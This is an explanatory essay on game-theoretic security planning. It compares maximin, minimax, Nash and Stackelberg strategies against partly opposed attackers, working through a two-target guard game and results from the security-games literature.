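# When Worst-Case Robustness Is the Right Target Against an Adversary Who Is Only Partly Opposed

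## Adversaries whose interests only partly oppose the defender's

Worst-case robustness is a design goal for things that somebody may attack, such as a bank's login page, a convoy route, an airport or an AI system. The designer identifies the most damaging attack against each possible defence, then picks the defence for which that attack does the least harm. This reasoning comes from game theory, the mathematical study of decisions whose results depend on what other people decide. It exactly suits one kind of opponent, one who wants the defender to lose and wants nothing else.

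Most adversaries want something other than the defender's loss. A thief wants money, and the owner's distress is a by-product. So a defender has to choose between planning for the attacker she probably faces, given what he wants, and planning for the worst possible attacker. Planning for the probable attacker uses what she knows about him, but can go badly if she is wrong. Planning for the worst requires no knowledge of him because it depends only on her own losses, but she may end up guarding against attacks that nobody would bother to make.

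### The guard game

*Manipulating a Learning Defender and Ways to Counteract* (Gan, Guo and colleagues, 2019) describes about the smallest security problem in which this choice matters. A defender has one guard to protect two targets, A and B, and an attacker can strike one of them. If he strikes the guarded target, he fails and both sides score 0. If he strikes the unguarded target, the defender loses 1 either way, while the attacker gains 3 from A or 1 from B.

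These scores are payoffs, numbers that measure how good an outcome is for one player. A loss is a payoff with its sign reversed. Each cell below lists the defender's payoff first.

| | Attacker strikes A | Attacker strikes B |
|---|---|---|
| Guard at A | 0, 0 | −1, 1 |
| Guard at B | −1, 3 | 0, 0 |

(Gan and colleagues also allow the defender to send the guard on vacation, but in their solution she never does.)

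If the attacker gained 1 from A as well, the two numbers in every cell would add up to zero. That would make it a zero-sum game, in which one player's gain is always exactly the other's loss. With the 3, it is a general-sum game, in which the payoffs don't have to add up to zero and interests may be partly opposed and partly shared. An attacker type is a full set of attacker payoffs, and the zero-sum type has the defender's payoffs with the signs reversed.

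A guard who always stands at A leaves B open every day, so the defender does better to randomise. Choosing between actions with fixed probabilities is called a mixed strategy. Suppose she posts the guard at A on 60 percent of days, chosen at random, and at B on the rest. Gan and colleagues assume, as is usual for such games, that the attacker can watch for long enough to learn the percentages but cannot tell where the guard will be today. A strike on A then succeeds 40 percent of the time and gives him 0.4 × 3 = 1.2 on average. A strike on B succeeds 60 percent of the time and gives him 0.6 × 1 = 0.6. These averages, which weight each payoff by its probability, are called expected payoffs, and the action with the highest one is the best response. His best response is to strike A, which gives the defender an expected payoff of −0.4.

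Now suppose the defender guards A on 80 percent of days because the attacker prefers that target. His expected payoff is now 0.6 from striking A and 0.8 from striking B, so he switches to B. Because B is unguarded on 80 percent of days, her expected loss doubles to 0.8. Her loss depends on his preferences as well as her own precautions.

Under the 60 percent schedule, the most damaging attack is a strike on B, with an expected loss of 0.6. An attacker with these payoffs would strike A instead, for an expected loss of 0.4. A defender who plans for the worst case uses the 0.6 figure to evaluate the schedule, while one who relies on the attacker's payoffs being 3 and 1 uses 0.4 and may underestimate her expected loss by a third if the attacker has different preferences.

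Security engineers usually assume that a defender must protect against every attack, according to Herley (2016) in *Security, Cyber-crime and Scale*. Herley thinks this threat model suits high-assurance settings but is entirely wrong for money-driven crime against two billion internet users. Economists have studied a related question. In *How damaging is zero-sum thinking to an agent's interests*, Hargreaves Heap and Seven (2026) examine whether people who always decide as if the world were zero-sum hurt themselves when it is not. They find, roughly, that such people do not always hurt themselves, and they say that, to the best of their knowledge, no one had studied the question systematically before.

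### Four ways in which opposition is partial

In the guard game, the attacker wants a strike on any given target to succeed and the defender wants it to fail. Their interests are only partly opposed because they value the targets differently. Car theft is similar. The owner loses the use of a car, and the thief gains what the car or its parts will fetch. The economist Justin Rao told Marketplace (2012), an American radio programme, that car thieves get about a dollar for every 25 dollars they cost society. The opposition is partial because this ratio varies from car to car, not because the gap is large. If every car fetched exactly one twenty-fifth of the harm its theft caused, thieves would target the cars whose loss hurts most. But an old car that a family cannot do without may be worth very little to a thief.

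An attack may also cost the attacker something that the defender does not receive. Knowing the name of someone's dog may occasionally open a bank account, as *Where Do All the Attacks Go?* (2011) points out, but finding out the names of a million people's dogs would cost far more than the information is worth. A fraudster working at that scale has to make a profit on average, so he does not attempt the attack, which is better for both him and his would-be victims. Formally, the cost lowers the attacker's payoff and leaves the defender's unchanged. *Solving Non-Zero Sum Multiagent Network Flow Security Games with Attack Costs* (Okamoto, Hazon and Sycara, 2012) uses such costs to turn a zero-sum problem about convoys into a general-sum one.

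A spammer is indifferent to the defender's loss. Rao and Reiley (2012), in *The Economics of Spam*, estimated that spam cost American firms and consumers almost $20 billion a year, while spammers and the merchants they advertised collected about $200 million worldwide. That income comes from the few people who buy, and the spammer gains nothing from wasting everyone else's time. He therefore has no reason to fight a filter that removes his messages only from the inboxes of people who would never buy, whereas a zero-sum adversary would fight it because it reduces the defender's loss.

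Sometimes both sides would rather not fight. In *The Strategy of Conflict*, the economist Schelling (1960) imagines a householder who takes a gun downstairs at night to investigate a noise and meets a burglar who also has a gun. The burglar may want only to leave quietly, and the householder may want him to. They disagree about who should have the silver, but neither wants anyone to be shot. Each may still shoot because he can't rely on the other not to shoot first.

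Schelling regarded pure conflict as a special case, which even in war would arise only if the war were one of complete extermination. In his view, winning a conflict means gaining by one's own standards, whether or not the other side loses. But *The Strategy of Inflicting Costs* (Schelling, 1967) still lists military problems that a planner can safely treat as zero-sum even when the wider contest is not: enciphering messages, avoiding predictable routines, and randomising when missile silos open. In each of these, resources are fixed and the planner is not trying to influence the enemy's intentions. The burglar's conflict with the householder is similarly mixed. Both want to avoid a gunfight, but while the burglar is still picking the lock, they share very few interests.

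### Measuring the opposition

The strictest test of opposition is binary. A two-player game is strictly competitive if, whenever both players change their mixed strategies, one player's expected payoff rises and the other's falls, or neither changes.

Every zero-sum game passes. It was long unclear how many others do. Luce and Raiffa relied in 1957 on the claim that strictly competitive games are just zero-sum games in other units, and Robert Aumann stated it outright in 1987, in both cases without a proof. In 2009 Adler, Daskalakis and Papadimitriou, in *A Note on Strictly Competitive Games*, supplied two. Write *d* for the defender's payoff in a cell and *a* for the attacker's. If the game is strictly competitive, there are two fixed numbers, λ greater than zero and μ, such that in every cell

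*a* = −λ*d* + μ.

One of the proofs starts by putting the defender's payoffs, and the attacker's with their signs reversed, each on a scale from 0 to 1. The cells that score 1 on one scale must score 1 on the other, and likewise for 0, because otherwise the players could move to a cell that one of them prefers and that is no worse for the other. Some pair of mixed strategies, using only the actions from a best cell and a worst cell, gives the defender the same payoff as the cell where the two scales disagree most. By strict competitiveness, the attacker must also be indifferent between that mixture and that cell, so the scales disagree by the same amount in both. The disagreement in the mixture is an average over cells, at least one of which has no disagreement, so it can equal the maximum only if the maximum is zero. The scales therefore agree everywhere. Khan, Pedersen and Schrittesser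 (2024), in *Two-Person Adversarial Games are Zero-Sum*, later proved a more general version that also covers games with infinitely many actions.

The defender can therefore ignore the scale of the attacker's payoffs. An attacker who gains 25, or 1/25, for each 1 the defender loses responds exactly as a zero-sum attacker would. If the game is strictly competitive, the probable attacker and the worst attacker behave alike, so the defender doesn't have to choose which one to plan for.

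Two sides can rank the outcomes in opposite orders and still share some interests. If an attacker can do nothing, spray graffiti or start a fire, these might be worth 0, 1 and 2 to him and 0, −1 and −10 to the building's owner. The rankings are exactly opposite, but both sides prefer certain graffiti to a gamble with a 60 percent chance of nothing and a 40 percent chance of fire, which is worth 0.8 to the attacker and −4 to the owner. Some textbooks define strict competition by the ranking of outcomes alone, without considering gambles over them. Adler and colleagues dismiss this wider class of games as being of no interest, but it might matter to a defender because it includes games in which the two sides share some interests.

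The guard game fails the test. The defender loses 1 from a successful strike on either target, while the attacker gains 3 from a strike on A and 1 from a strike on B, so no choice of λ and μ can turn −1 into both 3 and 1. Some changes would also benefit both sides. If the guard is at A and the attacker strikes B, the defender gets −1 and the attacker gets 1. If the defender instead tossed a coin to place the guard and the attacker struck A, their expected payoffs would be −0.5 and 1.5.

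For a measure of degree, Kalai and Kalai (2011), in *Cooperation in Two Person Games, Revisited*, offer a simple piece of arithmetic. Any two-player game splits, in exactly one way, into a common part, in which both players receive the same payoff, and an opposed part, which is zero-sum. The common part is half the sum of the payoffs and the opposed part is half their difference:

(*d*, *a*) = ((*d* + *a*)/2, (*d* + *a*)/2) + ((*d* − *a*)/2, (*a* − *d*)/2).

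Their example concerns two hot-dog vendors. When one sells at the beach and the other at the airport, they earn $600 and $80, which splits into $340 each plus a transfer of $260 from the second vendor to the first. The guard game's payoffs split the same way. When the guard is at B and the attacker strikes A, the defender gets −1 and the attacker gets 3. Half the sum is 1, so the common part is (1, 1). Half the difference is −2 for the defender and 2 for the attacker. Adding the two parts gives back −1 and 3.

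A common gain of 1 from a successful attack looks odd. It means that the attacker gains more than the defender loses, so that he could pay her 2 out of his 3 and leave both of them 1 ahead. Kalai and Kalai do assume that the players can make side payments and that money measures both payoffs. Vendors can meet those conditions. Guards and attackers mostly cannot, and without a common unit the split depends on an arbitrary choice of scale. Dividing all the attacker's payoffs by 3 changes nothing about how he behaves, but it does this to the two parts:

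| Successful strike | Payoffs | Common part | Opposed part |
|---|---|---|---|
| On A | −1, 3 | 1, 1 | −2, 2 |
| On B | −1, 1 | 0, 0 | −1, 1 |
| On A, attacker's payoffs divided by 3 | −1, 1 | 0, 0 | −1, 1 |
| On B, attacker's payoffs divided by 3 | −1, 1/3 | −1/3, −1/3 | −2/3, 2/3 |

A shared gain from strikes on A has become a shared dislike of strikes on B. Schelling faced the same difficulty when he asked whether a general should count the enemy's costs as gains. Comparing the two sides' costs requires an exchange rate between them, and neither national income nor the currency market provides the right one.

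Splitting the payoffs into a common part and an opposed part is informative when dollars are a fair measure for both sides. By Rao and Reiley's figures, the payoffs from spam, compared with a world without it, are about −$20 billion for the public and $0.2 billion for the spammers. The common part is −$9.9 billion each, and the opposed part is −$10.1 billion for the public and $10.1 billion for the spammers. The true common loss is probably larger, because the cost figure is American and the revenue figure is worldwide. By this accounting, nearly half of the public's loss is waste that both sides would share an interest in avoiding if they could strike a deal.

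The half-sum also includes payoffs that don't affect either player's choice. If the attacker received an extra 10 whatever happened, the common part would rise by 5 in every cell, but neither player would act differently. *Strategic Decompositions of Normal Form Games* (2016) therefore splits games more finely, into four parts, one of which contains only such nonstrategic payoffs.

The opposed part can lead a defender into a different mistake, which is to judge outcomes by how her payoff compares with the attacker's. Hargreaves Heap and Seven note that any two-player game becomes zero-sum if each player cares only about the difference between the two payoffs, and half that difference is exactly the opposed part. In the original units, such a defender would count a successful strike on A as twice as bad as one on B because it puts the attacker further ahead, even though she loses 1 either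 way. This rivalry changes what she wants, whereas worst-case planning changes only what she assumes about the attacker's payoffs.

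## Maximin, minimax, Nash and Stackelberg strategies

A defender who has written down the payoffs still needs a rule for choosing a schedule. The four standard rules in game theory are maximin, minimax, Nash and Stackelberg. All four give the same schedule in a zero-sum game, but in the guard game maximin gives a different schedule from the one the other three agree on.

### Definitions

Let *x* be the defender's mixed strategy and *y* the attacker's, and let *d*(*x*, *y*) and *a*(*x*, *y*) be the expected payoffs to the defender and the attacker.

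A maximin strategy is the strategy whose worst possible payoff to oneself is highest. For each *x*, the defender works out which attack would hurt her most, and she then picks the *x* for which that attack hurts least. The payoff she can guarantee in this way is her security level:

*v* = max over *x* of [ min over *y* of *d*(*x*, *y*) ].

The attacker's payoffs do not appear in this formula.

A minimax strategy holds the opponent's best attainable payoff as low as possible. The defender chooses *x* to reach

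min over *x* of [ max over *y* of *a*(*x*, *y*) ].

The defender's minimax strategy does not depend on her own payoffs. Keeping the attacker's payoff low is still closely connected to the strategies that do serve her interests, though it seems an odd aim for someone who only wants to protect two targets.

A Nash equilibrium is a pair of strategies, *x′* and *y′*, each of which is a best response to the other:

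*d*(*x′*, *y′*) ≥ *d*(*x*, *y′*) for every *x*, and *a*(*x′*, *y′*) ≥ *a*(*x′*, *y*) for every *y*.

A Nash strategy is one player's strategy in such a pair. It suits players who choose without seeing each other's choice. John Nash proved in 1951 that every two-player game with finitely many actions has at least one equilibrium.

A Stackelberg commitment is the best strategy for a defender who moves first and whose strategy the attacker observes before responding in his own interest. If *b*(*x*) is his best response to *x*, she chooses *x* to reach

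max over *x* of *d*(*x*, *b*(*x*)).

If several responses are equally good for the follower, he is usually assumed to pick the one the leader prefers. This assumption is reasonable because, as *Stackelberg Security Games* (Sinha, Fang and colleagues, 2018) explains, she can usually make him strictly prefer that response by changing her strategy very slightly. In 2007, police at Los Angeles International Airport began using a program based on this model to randomise road checkpoints, and the US Federal Air Marshal Service adopted another in 2009.

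In machine learning, "minimax" training means training a model to minimise its own greatest loss over a set of possible attacks. This is the same as maximising its lowest payoff, so minimax training is a search for a maximin strategy. A minimax strategy as defined above concerns the opponent's payoff instead.

### Why the four coincide in zero-sum games

In a zero-sum game *a* = −*d*, so the attacker's highest payoff against *x* is the negative of the defender's lowest. Minimizing his highest payoff therefore maximizes her lowest, and the minimax and maximin strategies coincide. An attacker who observes *x* and maximizes his own payoff also minimizes hers. Committing to *x* then earns her exactly what *x* guarantees, so the Stackelberg commitment is also a maximin strategy.

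To bring in Nash equilibrium we need a theorem that John von Neumann proved in 1928. For any zero-sum game with finitely many actions,

max over *x* of [ min over *y* of *d*(*x*, *y*) ] = min over *y* of [ max over *x* of *d*(*x*, *y*) ].

On the left the defender reveals her mixed strategy and the attacker replies, and on the right the order is reversed. She can't do worse by replying than by going first, so the right side is at least as large as the left. By the theorem, the two sides are equal if both players can randomise. Suppose that the attacker in the guard game gained 1 from either target, and that neither player could randomise. The left side would be −1, because he would strike whichever target she left open, and the right side would be 0, because she would guard whichever target he had announced. If both could randomise, both sides would be −1/2.

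The lecture notes *Non-Cooperative Games* derive the theorem from linear programming, which maximises a linear quantity under linear constraints. The defender looks for the largest number *v* such that some mixture of her actions gives her at least *v* against every attack. The attacker looks for the smallest number *w* such that some mixture of his attacks holds her to at most *w*, whatever she does. The two problems are duals of each other, and by a general result about dual problems, the two numbers are equal.

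If *V* is the common number, the defender has a strategy that guarantees her at least *V*, and the attacker has one that holds her to at most *V*. When they use these strategies, she gets exactly *V* and neither player can gain by changing, so the strategies form a Nash equilibrium. Conversely, her payoff in any Nash equilibrium is at least *V*, because she could have played her maximin strategy. In a zero-sum game, the attacker's best response is also the worst attack for her, so her equilibrium strategy guarantees at least *V* against every attack and is therefore a maximin strategy.

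Because the strategies coincide, they are also easy to compute. In a zero-sum model of competing robotaxi firms, *Deterministic Stackelberg Strategies in Robotaxi Assignment Games* (2026) computes the leading firm's best mixed commitment with a single linear program, whereas general-sum games usually require several. The paper also notes the classic result that a leader in a zero-sum game gains nothing over the value *V* by committing to a mixed strategy.

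### Why they come apart elsewhere

Every step above relied on *a* = −*d*, or on the harmless change of scale that strictly competitive games allow. In other games, as Hargreaves Heap and Seven point out, a player needs to know only their own payoffs to use maximin, but needs to know the opponent's to use minimax. Because the two rules use different payoffs, they usually lead to different strategies. Both in effect treat the game as zero-sum. Maximin replaces the attacker's payoffs with the negative of the defender's, and minimax replaces the defender's payoffs with the negative of the attacker's.

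Korzhyk, Yin and colleagues (2011), in *Stackelberg vs. Nash in Security Games*, give an example in which a defender has one guard for three targets. The attacker gains 1 from any unguarded target and nothing from a guarded one. The defender gains 1, 2 or 3 by catching him at the first, second or third target, and nothing if she misses him. Her minimax strategy is to guard each target with probability 1/3, because he values them equally. Her maximin strategy is to guard them with probabilities 6/11, 3/11 and 2/11, which gives her an expected payoff of 6/11 whichever one he attacks.

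The same paper gives a smaller game, unrelated to security, in which commitment changes what the leader should do. The leader chooses the row, and each cell lists her payoff first.

| | Left | Right |
|---|---|---|
| Up | 1, 1 | 3, 0 |
| Down | 0, 0 | 2, 1 |

Up gives the leader 1 more than Down whatever the follower does. If they choose at the same time, the Nash equilibrium is Up and Left, and each gets 1. Up is also her maximin strategy, with a security level of 1. If he can observe her strategy before he chooses, her Stackelberg strategy is to toss a fair coin between Up and Down. That leaves him indifferent, he breaks the tie in her favour by playing Right, and she gets 2.5 on average. The coin toss is also her minimax strategy, since it limits his expected payoff to 1/2.

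The leader's randomising matters here. *On the commitment value and commitment optimal strategies in bimatrix games* (2016) shows that, except in degenerate games, a best commitment to a single action is also a Nash strategy. If another action gave the leader a higher payoff against the follower's response, she could mix in a little of it without changing that response, so the single action would not have been her best commitment.

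### The guard game solved

Let *p* be the probability that the guard stands at A. The expected payoffs are:

| | Defender | Attacker |
|---|---|---|
| Strike on A | −(1 − *p*) | 3(1 − *p*) |
| Strike on B | −*p* | *p* |

To find the maximin strategy, the defender looks only at her own column. If *p* is above 1/2, a strike on B hurts her more, and if it is below 1/2, a strike on A does. Her worst payoff is highest when both strikes hurt her equally, at *p* = 1/2, where she gets −1/2 wherever he strikes.

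To find the minimax strategy, she looks only at the attacker's column. His best payoff is the larger of 3(1 − *p*), from attacking A, and *p*, from attacking B. Guarding A more often lowers the first and raises the second, so his best payoff is lowest when the two are equal. This happens at *p* = 3/4, where he gets 3/4.

For the Nash equilibrium, suppose that neither side sees the other's choice. No pair of fixed actions is stable, because he would strike whichever target she left open and she would then move the guard there. Both must therefore randomise. A player is willing to randomise only between actions with the same expected payoff, so the attacker's payoffs determine the defender's probabilities and vice versa. The attacker is indifferent between the two targets at *p* = 3/4. If he strikes A with probability *q*, the defender loses 1 − *q* on average with the guard at A and *q* with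 the guard at B, so she is indifferent at *q* = 1/2. In equilibrium she guards A three-quarters of the time, he strikes each target half the time, and her expected payoff is −1/2.

Under Stackelberg commitment, the attacker sees the defender's *p* before he chooses a target. He strikes A while *p* is below 3/4, and her loss of 1 − *p* shrinks as she guards A more. Once *p* passes 3/4, he switches to B and her loss jumps to more than 3/4. She should therefore set *p* as close to 3/4 as she can without passing it. At *p* = 0.74, he expects 0.78 from A and 0.74 from B, so he strikes A and she loses 0.26. Her payoff approaches −1/4 as *p* approaches 3/4, and Gan and colleagues report this limit, at exactly *p* = 3/4, as the solution.

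| Strategy | Chance that the guard is at A | Payoff it guarantees | Payoff against the attacker's Nash strategy | Payoff if this attacker observes it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maximin | 1/2 | −1/2 | −1/2 | −1/2 |
| Minimax, Nash and Stackelberg | 3/4 | −3/4 | −1/2 | −1/4 (in the limit) |

The second schedule guarantees only −3/4 because B is unguarded three-quarters of the time. Against an attacker who plays his Nash strategy, it earns no more than maximin, as happens in a class of games. It beats maximin only if he strikes A more than half the time, and the defender can count on that only if he prefers A and is watching her.

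### Why a Nash payoff above the security level is not a guarantee

A short argument shows that no Nash equilibrium can pay the defender less than her security level. Let *m* be her maximin strategy and (*x′*, *y′*) any equilibrium. Then

*d*(*x′*, *y′*) ≥ *d*(*m*, *y′*) ≥ *v*.

The left inequality holds because *x′* is a best response to *y′*, so she would not gain by switching to *m*. The right inequality holds because *m* gives her at least *v* against any strategy her opponent plays.

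The best observed commitment also gives her at least *v*, because she could commit to *m*, which guarantees at least *v* however the attacker responds. A badly chosen commitment, such as the 80 percent schedule, can be worse. *Leadership games with convex strategy sets* (von Stengel and Zamir, 2010) proves that a leader's equilibrium payoffs, taken as a set, are at least as high as her Nash payoffs. This is easy to see when the attacker breaks ties in her favor. She can commit to *x′*, and since *y′* is still a best response, the attacker will respond with *y′* or with something she likes at least as much.

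A Nash strategy may give her a higher payoff than maximin, but it can be less safe, because the inequality bounds her payoff only when the attacker plays *y′*. In the guard game, he needs no unusual motive to play something else. When she guards A three-quarters of the time, he expects 3/4 from either target, so he can strike B every time without lowering his expected payoff. Her payoff then falls to −3/4, below her security level of −1/2.

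Hargreaves Heap and Seven warn that both players can also follow Nash strategies and still end up below their security levels. In the game of chicken, two drivers speed towards each other, and each can yield or go straight. In the version in *Non-Cooperative Games*, both get 2 if both yield and 0 if neither does. If only one yields, that driver gets 1 and the other gets 3. Each driver's security level is 1, because yielding guarantees at least that much. The game has two equilibria without randomising, and in each of them one driver yields and the other goes straight. If each driver plays her part in the equilibrium she prefers, both go straight and get 0.

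### What holds in security games

The guard game is a security game, a family in which Nash strategies behave better than this. In a security game, as normally defined, the attacker strikes one target, and the payoffs depend only on which target it is and whether a guard covers it. Covering the target always helps the defender and hurts the attacker, though not necessarily by the same amount. Yin, Korzhyk and colleagues studied these games in a 2010 conference paper, which Korzhyk and colleagues extended in a 2011 journal version with the same title.

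They prove that the defender's Nash strategies in a security game are exactly her minimax strategies. The proof makes the game zero-sum by replacing her payoffs with the negatives of the attacker's. This changes how much she gains from covering each target but never whether she gains, and adjusting the attacker's probabilities cancels the change. Her Nash strategies are therefore the same as in the zero-sum game, where Nash and minimax strategies coincide. In the guard game, the replacement means she loses 3 from a successful strike at A and 1 from one at B. In equilibrium, the attacker now strikes A a quarter of the time instead of half, while she still guards A three quarters of the time.

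Nash strategies in security games are therefore interchangeable. If the defender takes her strategy from one equilibrium and the attacker takes his from another, the result is still an equilibrium, so they cannot miscoordinate as players do when they collide in chicken. The attacker gets the same payoff in every equilibrium, but the defender's payoff can vary. In one of the paper's examples, her only Nash strategy gives her a payoff of 1 or 2/3, depending on which of his equilibrium strategies the attacker uses.

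The Stackelberg result requires a condition the paper calls "subsets of schedules are schedules": a guard who can cover several targets on one shift must also be able to cover only some of them. Under this condition, every Stackelberg strategy is also a minimax strategy, and so a Nash strategy. Suppose the guard committed to a strategy that left the attacker with more than the minimum she could hold him to. She could then cover all of his favourite targets a little more, adjusting the amounts so that they stayed his favourites. He would still strike one of them and she would do better, so her original commitment wasn't the best one. The condition is needed because this adjustment may require her to cover one target on a shift without covering the others.

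The condition holds at Los Angeles airport, where each unit covers one place at a time, but fails for air marshals, who must fly complete tours. Korzhyk and colleagues show how this can cause a problem with an example in which one guard must cover two targets together or not at all. If the first target is attacked, the defender gets 10 if it is covered and 9 if it isn't. If the second is attacked, she gets −2 if it is covered and −3 if it isn't. The attacker switches to the second target if she covers the pair more than half the time. If he can observe how often she covers them, she does so exactly half the time, he attacks the first target, and she gets 9.5 on average. If he can't, she can't influence his choice this way, and in the only equilibrium she always covers the pair, he attacks the second target, and she gets −2.

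Such cases seem to be uncommon. The researchers simulated 1,000 random games for each setting, all with ten targets and one attack. When guards covered sets of two or three targets, the share of games in which the Stackelberg strategy was not a Nash strategy was generally below 6 percent, and it fell to zero as the number of available schedules grew.

A stronger result holds when every guard can cover any single target. If no fully covered target gives the attacker exactly his minimax payoff, the defender has only one minimax strategy, which is also her only Nash strategy and her only Stackelberg strategy. The guard game meets this condition because a covered target gives the attacker 0 and his minimax payoff is 3/4, so three of the four rules produce the same schedule.

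### When the attacker may not be watching

A defender may not know whether an attacker will observe her strategy, because surveillance takes time and money and plain-clothes officers are hard to count. That makes it hard to choose between a Stackelberg strategy, which is designed for an attacker who observes it, and a Nash strategy, which is designed for one who doesn't. In a security game that satisfies the condition on schedules, her Stackelberg strategy is also a Nash strategy, so she can use it in both cases. Korzhyk and colleagues model her uncertainty as a larger game in which chance determines whether the attacker sees her strategy. They prove that a strategy that is both Stackelberg and Nash is an equilibrium choice whatever the probability of being seen, so she doesn't need to estimate that probability.

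Stackelberg and Nash strategies can differ when the attacker can strike several targets at once. A guard can deter an attack or limit its damage, but only an attacker who sees the guard can be deterred. Suppose the defender loses 11 if a sensitive target is struck unguarded and 10 if it is struck guarded. For each of two other targets, she loses 3 if it is struck unguarded and nothing if it is guarded. The attacker can strike two of the three, and he prefers the sensitive target if all are equally exposed. In an example of this kind from the same paper, a defender who is being watched guards the sensitive target two-thirds of the time, just often enough that he strikes the other two instead, and her expected loss is 5. In the only Nash equilibrium, she never guards the sensitive target, because he will strike it anyway and a guard there reduces her loss by only 1. Her expected loss is then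 12.5. The two strategies also often differed in the random games with two or three attacks.

Outside security games, uncertainty about whether the follower sees the leader's strategy can change the form of that strategy. *Solving Stackelberg Games with Uncertain Observability* (Korzhyk, Conitzer and Parr, 2011) describes a game in which the leader gets 0.5 in the only Nash equilibrium and about 9.1 from the best observed commitment. She has two equally good commitments, mirror images of each other. If the follower sees her strategy 99 percent of the time, the only equilibrium has her toss a coin to decide which one to use. If she always used the same one, a follower who couldn't see it would still expect it, and she would gain by switching to the other.

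An attacker may also watch for too short a time. Suppose he observes the guard game for ten days, assumes the frequencies he sees are the true ones, and strikes B if the guard was at A on eight or more days. Under the 74 percent schedule this happens about half the time, and the defender's expected loss rises from 0.26 to about 0.50. Under the 60 percent schedule her expected loss is only about 0.43, because he is less likely to strike B by mistake. *Robust Commitments and Partial Reputation* (2019) finds more generally that the ideal Stackelberg commitment can be far from ideal when the follower has only finitely many observations. In a zero-sum game the follower's errors can only help the leader, because his correct response is the one that hurts her most. His errors hurt the defender in the guard game because she wants him to strike A, which is also his correct response.

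The equivalence results settle the choice between Stackelberg and Nash for many security games, but they don't settle whether to use maximin instead. Korzhyk and colleagues assume that both players know each other's payoffs, and they call this at best an approximation of the truth. In the Stackelberg model, the defender needs to know the attacker's payoffs, but the attacker only needs to see her strategy. In the Nash model, he must also know her payoffs, which they consider much harder to justify in practice. Suppose the defender in the guard game is wrong about the attacker's payoffs, and he actually gains 1 from either target. If she guards A with probability 3/4, he will strike B and she will lose 3/4 on average. Tossing a coin each morning to decide which target to guard would have limited her average loss to 1/2.

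## Games in which planning for the worst case costs little

Even if the attacker in the guard game prefers A, the defender does no worse by tossing a coin than at the Nash equilibrium, as long as he chooses his target without watching her. She gets −1/2 on average either way. Game theorists have argued since the 1960s about games with this property, in which maximin can look sensible even though neither player is trying to hurt the other.

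### Unprofitable games

The economist John Harsanyi called a two-player game unprofitable when neither player gets more in equilibrium than their security level, the payoff they can guarantee with a maximin strategy. Zero-sum games are unprofitable, but their maximin strategies are also their equilibrium strategies, so players don't have to choose between the two. In general-sum games, the two can differ and still give the same expected payoff, which makes it unclear which to play.

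*Competitive Safety Analysis* (Tennenholtz, 2011) starts from an example that the game theorist Robert Aumann published in 1985. The row player's payoff comes first in each cell.

| | Left | Right |
|---|---|---|
| Top | 2, 6 | 4, 2 |
| Bottom | 6, 0 | 0, 4 |

Both players prefer the outcome (Top, Left) to (Bottom, Right), so their interests are only partly opposed. The row player's maximin strategy is to play Top with probability 3/4. Her expected payoff is then 3/4 × 2 + 1/4 × 6 = 3 against Left and 3/4 × 4 = 3 against Right. In the only Nash equilibrium, both players choose each of their actions with probability 1/2, and her expected payoff is also 3.

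| Row player's strategy | Payoff against Left | Payoff against Right | Payoff against his Nash strategy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maximin (Top with probability 3/4) | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Nash (Top with probability 1/2) | 4 | 2 | 3 |

The column player is in the same position. He guarantees a payoff of 3 by playing Left with probability 1/4. This equals his equilibrium payoff, but his Nash strategy guarantees only 2.

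Her Nash strategy does better than her maximin strategy if he plays Left more than half the time, and worse if he plays it less. The equilibrium gives her no reason to expect either, so by playing her Nash strategy she takes a risk for no gain that the theory predicts. The risk is larger in a game that Harsanyi discussed in 1964. One player's Nash and maximin strategies both earn 3/2 in equilibrium, but the maximin strategy guarantees that amount and the Nash strategy guarantees only 0.4.

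According to Hargreaves Heap and Seven, Harsanyi defended maximin as the rational choice in unprofitable games, and Aumann and Michael Maschler leaned toward the same view in 1972. Aumann wrote more bluntly in 1985 that "it is hard to see why the players would use their equilibrium strategies".

Two players who both follow this advice are not in equilibrium. If the column player in Aumann's game plays Left with probability 1/4, the row player can get 1/4 × 2 + 3/4 × 4 = 3.5 by always playing Top. If he foresees that, he should play Left, in which case she should play Bottom, and so on. The only equilibrium is for both players to toss a coin. But the column player's maximin strategy still earns him 3 if the row player switches to Top, as it does whatever she plays. The instability is therefore much less of a problem for someone deciding what to do than for someone predicting how the game will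 go.

In *An experimental investigation of unprofitable games*, Morgan and Sefton (2002) had people play two such games, which differed in how risky the Nash strategy was. The results supported the doubts about Nash play, but not the expectation that players would choose maximin instead. Neither theory accounted for more than 53 percent of choices in either game, and players did not settle on one strategy or the other as the experiment went on. The relative success of the two theories also depended on how risky the Nash strategy was, although that riskiness does not affect the equilibrium payoff.

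In *Man versus Nash*, Shachat, Swarthout and Wei (2011) removed the uncertainty about the opponent by having people play against a computer that used its Nash strategy. Only a minority played consistently with their own Nash strategy. In the unprofitable game, a larger share came closer to what the paper calls the minimax strategy, a term often used for maximin in work on these games. Those people gave up nothing by playing safe. Hargreaves Heap and Seven prove that if an equilibrium gives a player exactly her security level, every maximin strategy she has is a best response to her opponent's part of that equilibrium. The experiment is therefore evidence about people's habits, but it can't show whether they would accept a lower payoff for safety.

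### Why the payoffs coincide

Tennenholtz proves that Aumann's example is typical of small games. His theorem covers generic, non-reducible games with two players and two actions each. Generic means that switching actions always changes a player's own payoff if the opponent's action stays the same. Non-reducible means that neither player has an action that is at least as good as the other whatever the opponent does. If a player's maximin strategy in such a game mixes both actions, her security level equals her payoff in a Nash equilibrium.

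To see why, write the row player's payoffs as *a* and *b* in the top row and *c* and *d* in the bottom row. Neither of her actions is always better, so one must be better against Left and the other against Right. There is then some probability *q* of Left, strictly between 0 and 1, that makes her indifferent:

*qa* + (1 − *q*)*b* = *qc* + (1 − *q*)*d*.

Solving for *q* gives (*d* − *b*)/(*a* − *b* − *c* + *d*), and putting this back into either side gives her payoff:

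(*ad* − *bc*)/(*a* − *b* − *c* + *d*).

By the same reasoning, she has a mixture that makes him indifferent. If each player makes the other indifferent, neither can gain by changing, so the two mixtures form a Nash equilibrium. Her payoff in this equilibrium is the fraction above.

Now take her maximin strategy, and let *p* be the probability that it gives to Top. It must earn the same against Left as against Right. If it earned less against one of them, she could raise that lower payoff by shifting a little probability between her actions, and her guarantee would improve. So

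*pa* + (1 − *p*)*c* = *pb* + (1 − *p*)*d*.

This is the equilibrium condition with *b* and *c* exchanged and *p* in place of *q*. Exchanging *b* and *c* does not change the payoff fraction, so the guarantee equals the equilibrium payoff. In Aumann's game the fraction is (0 − 24)/(2 − 4 − 6 + 0) = 3.

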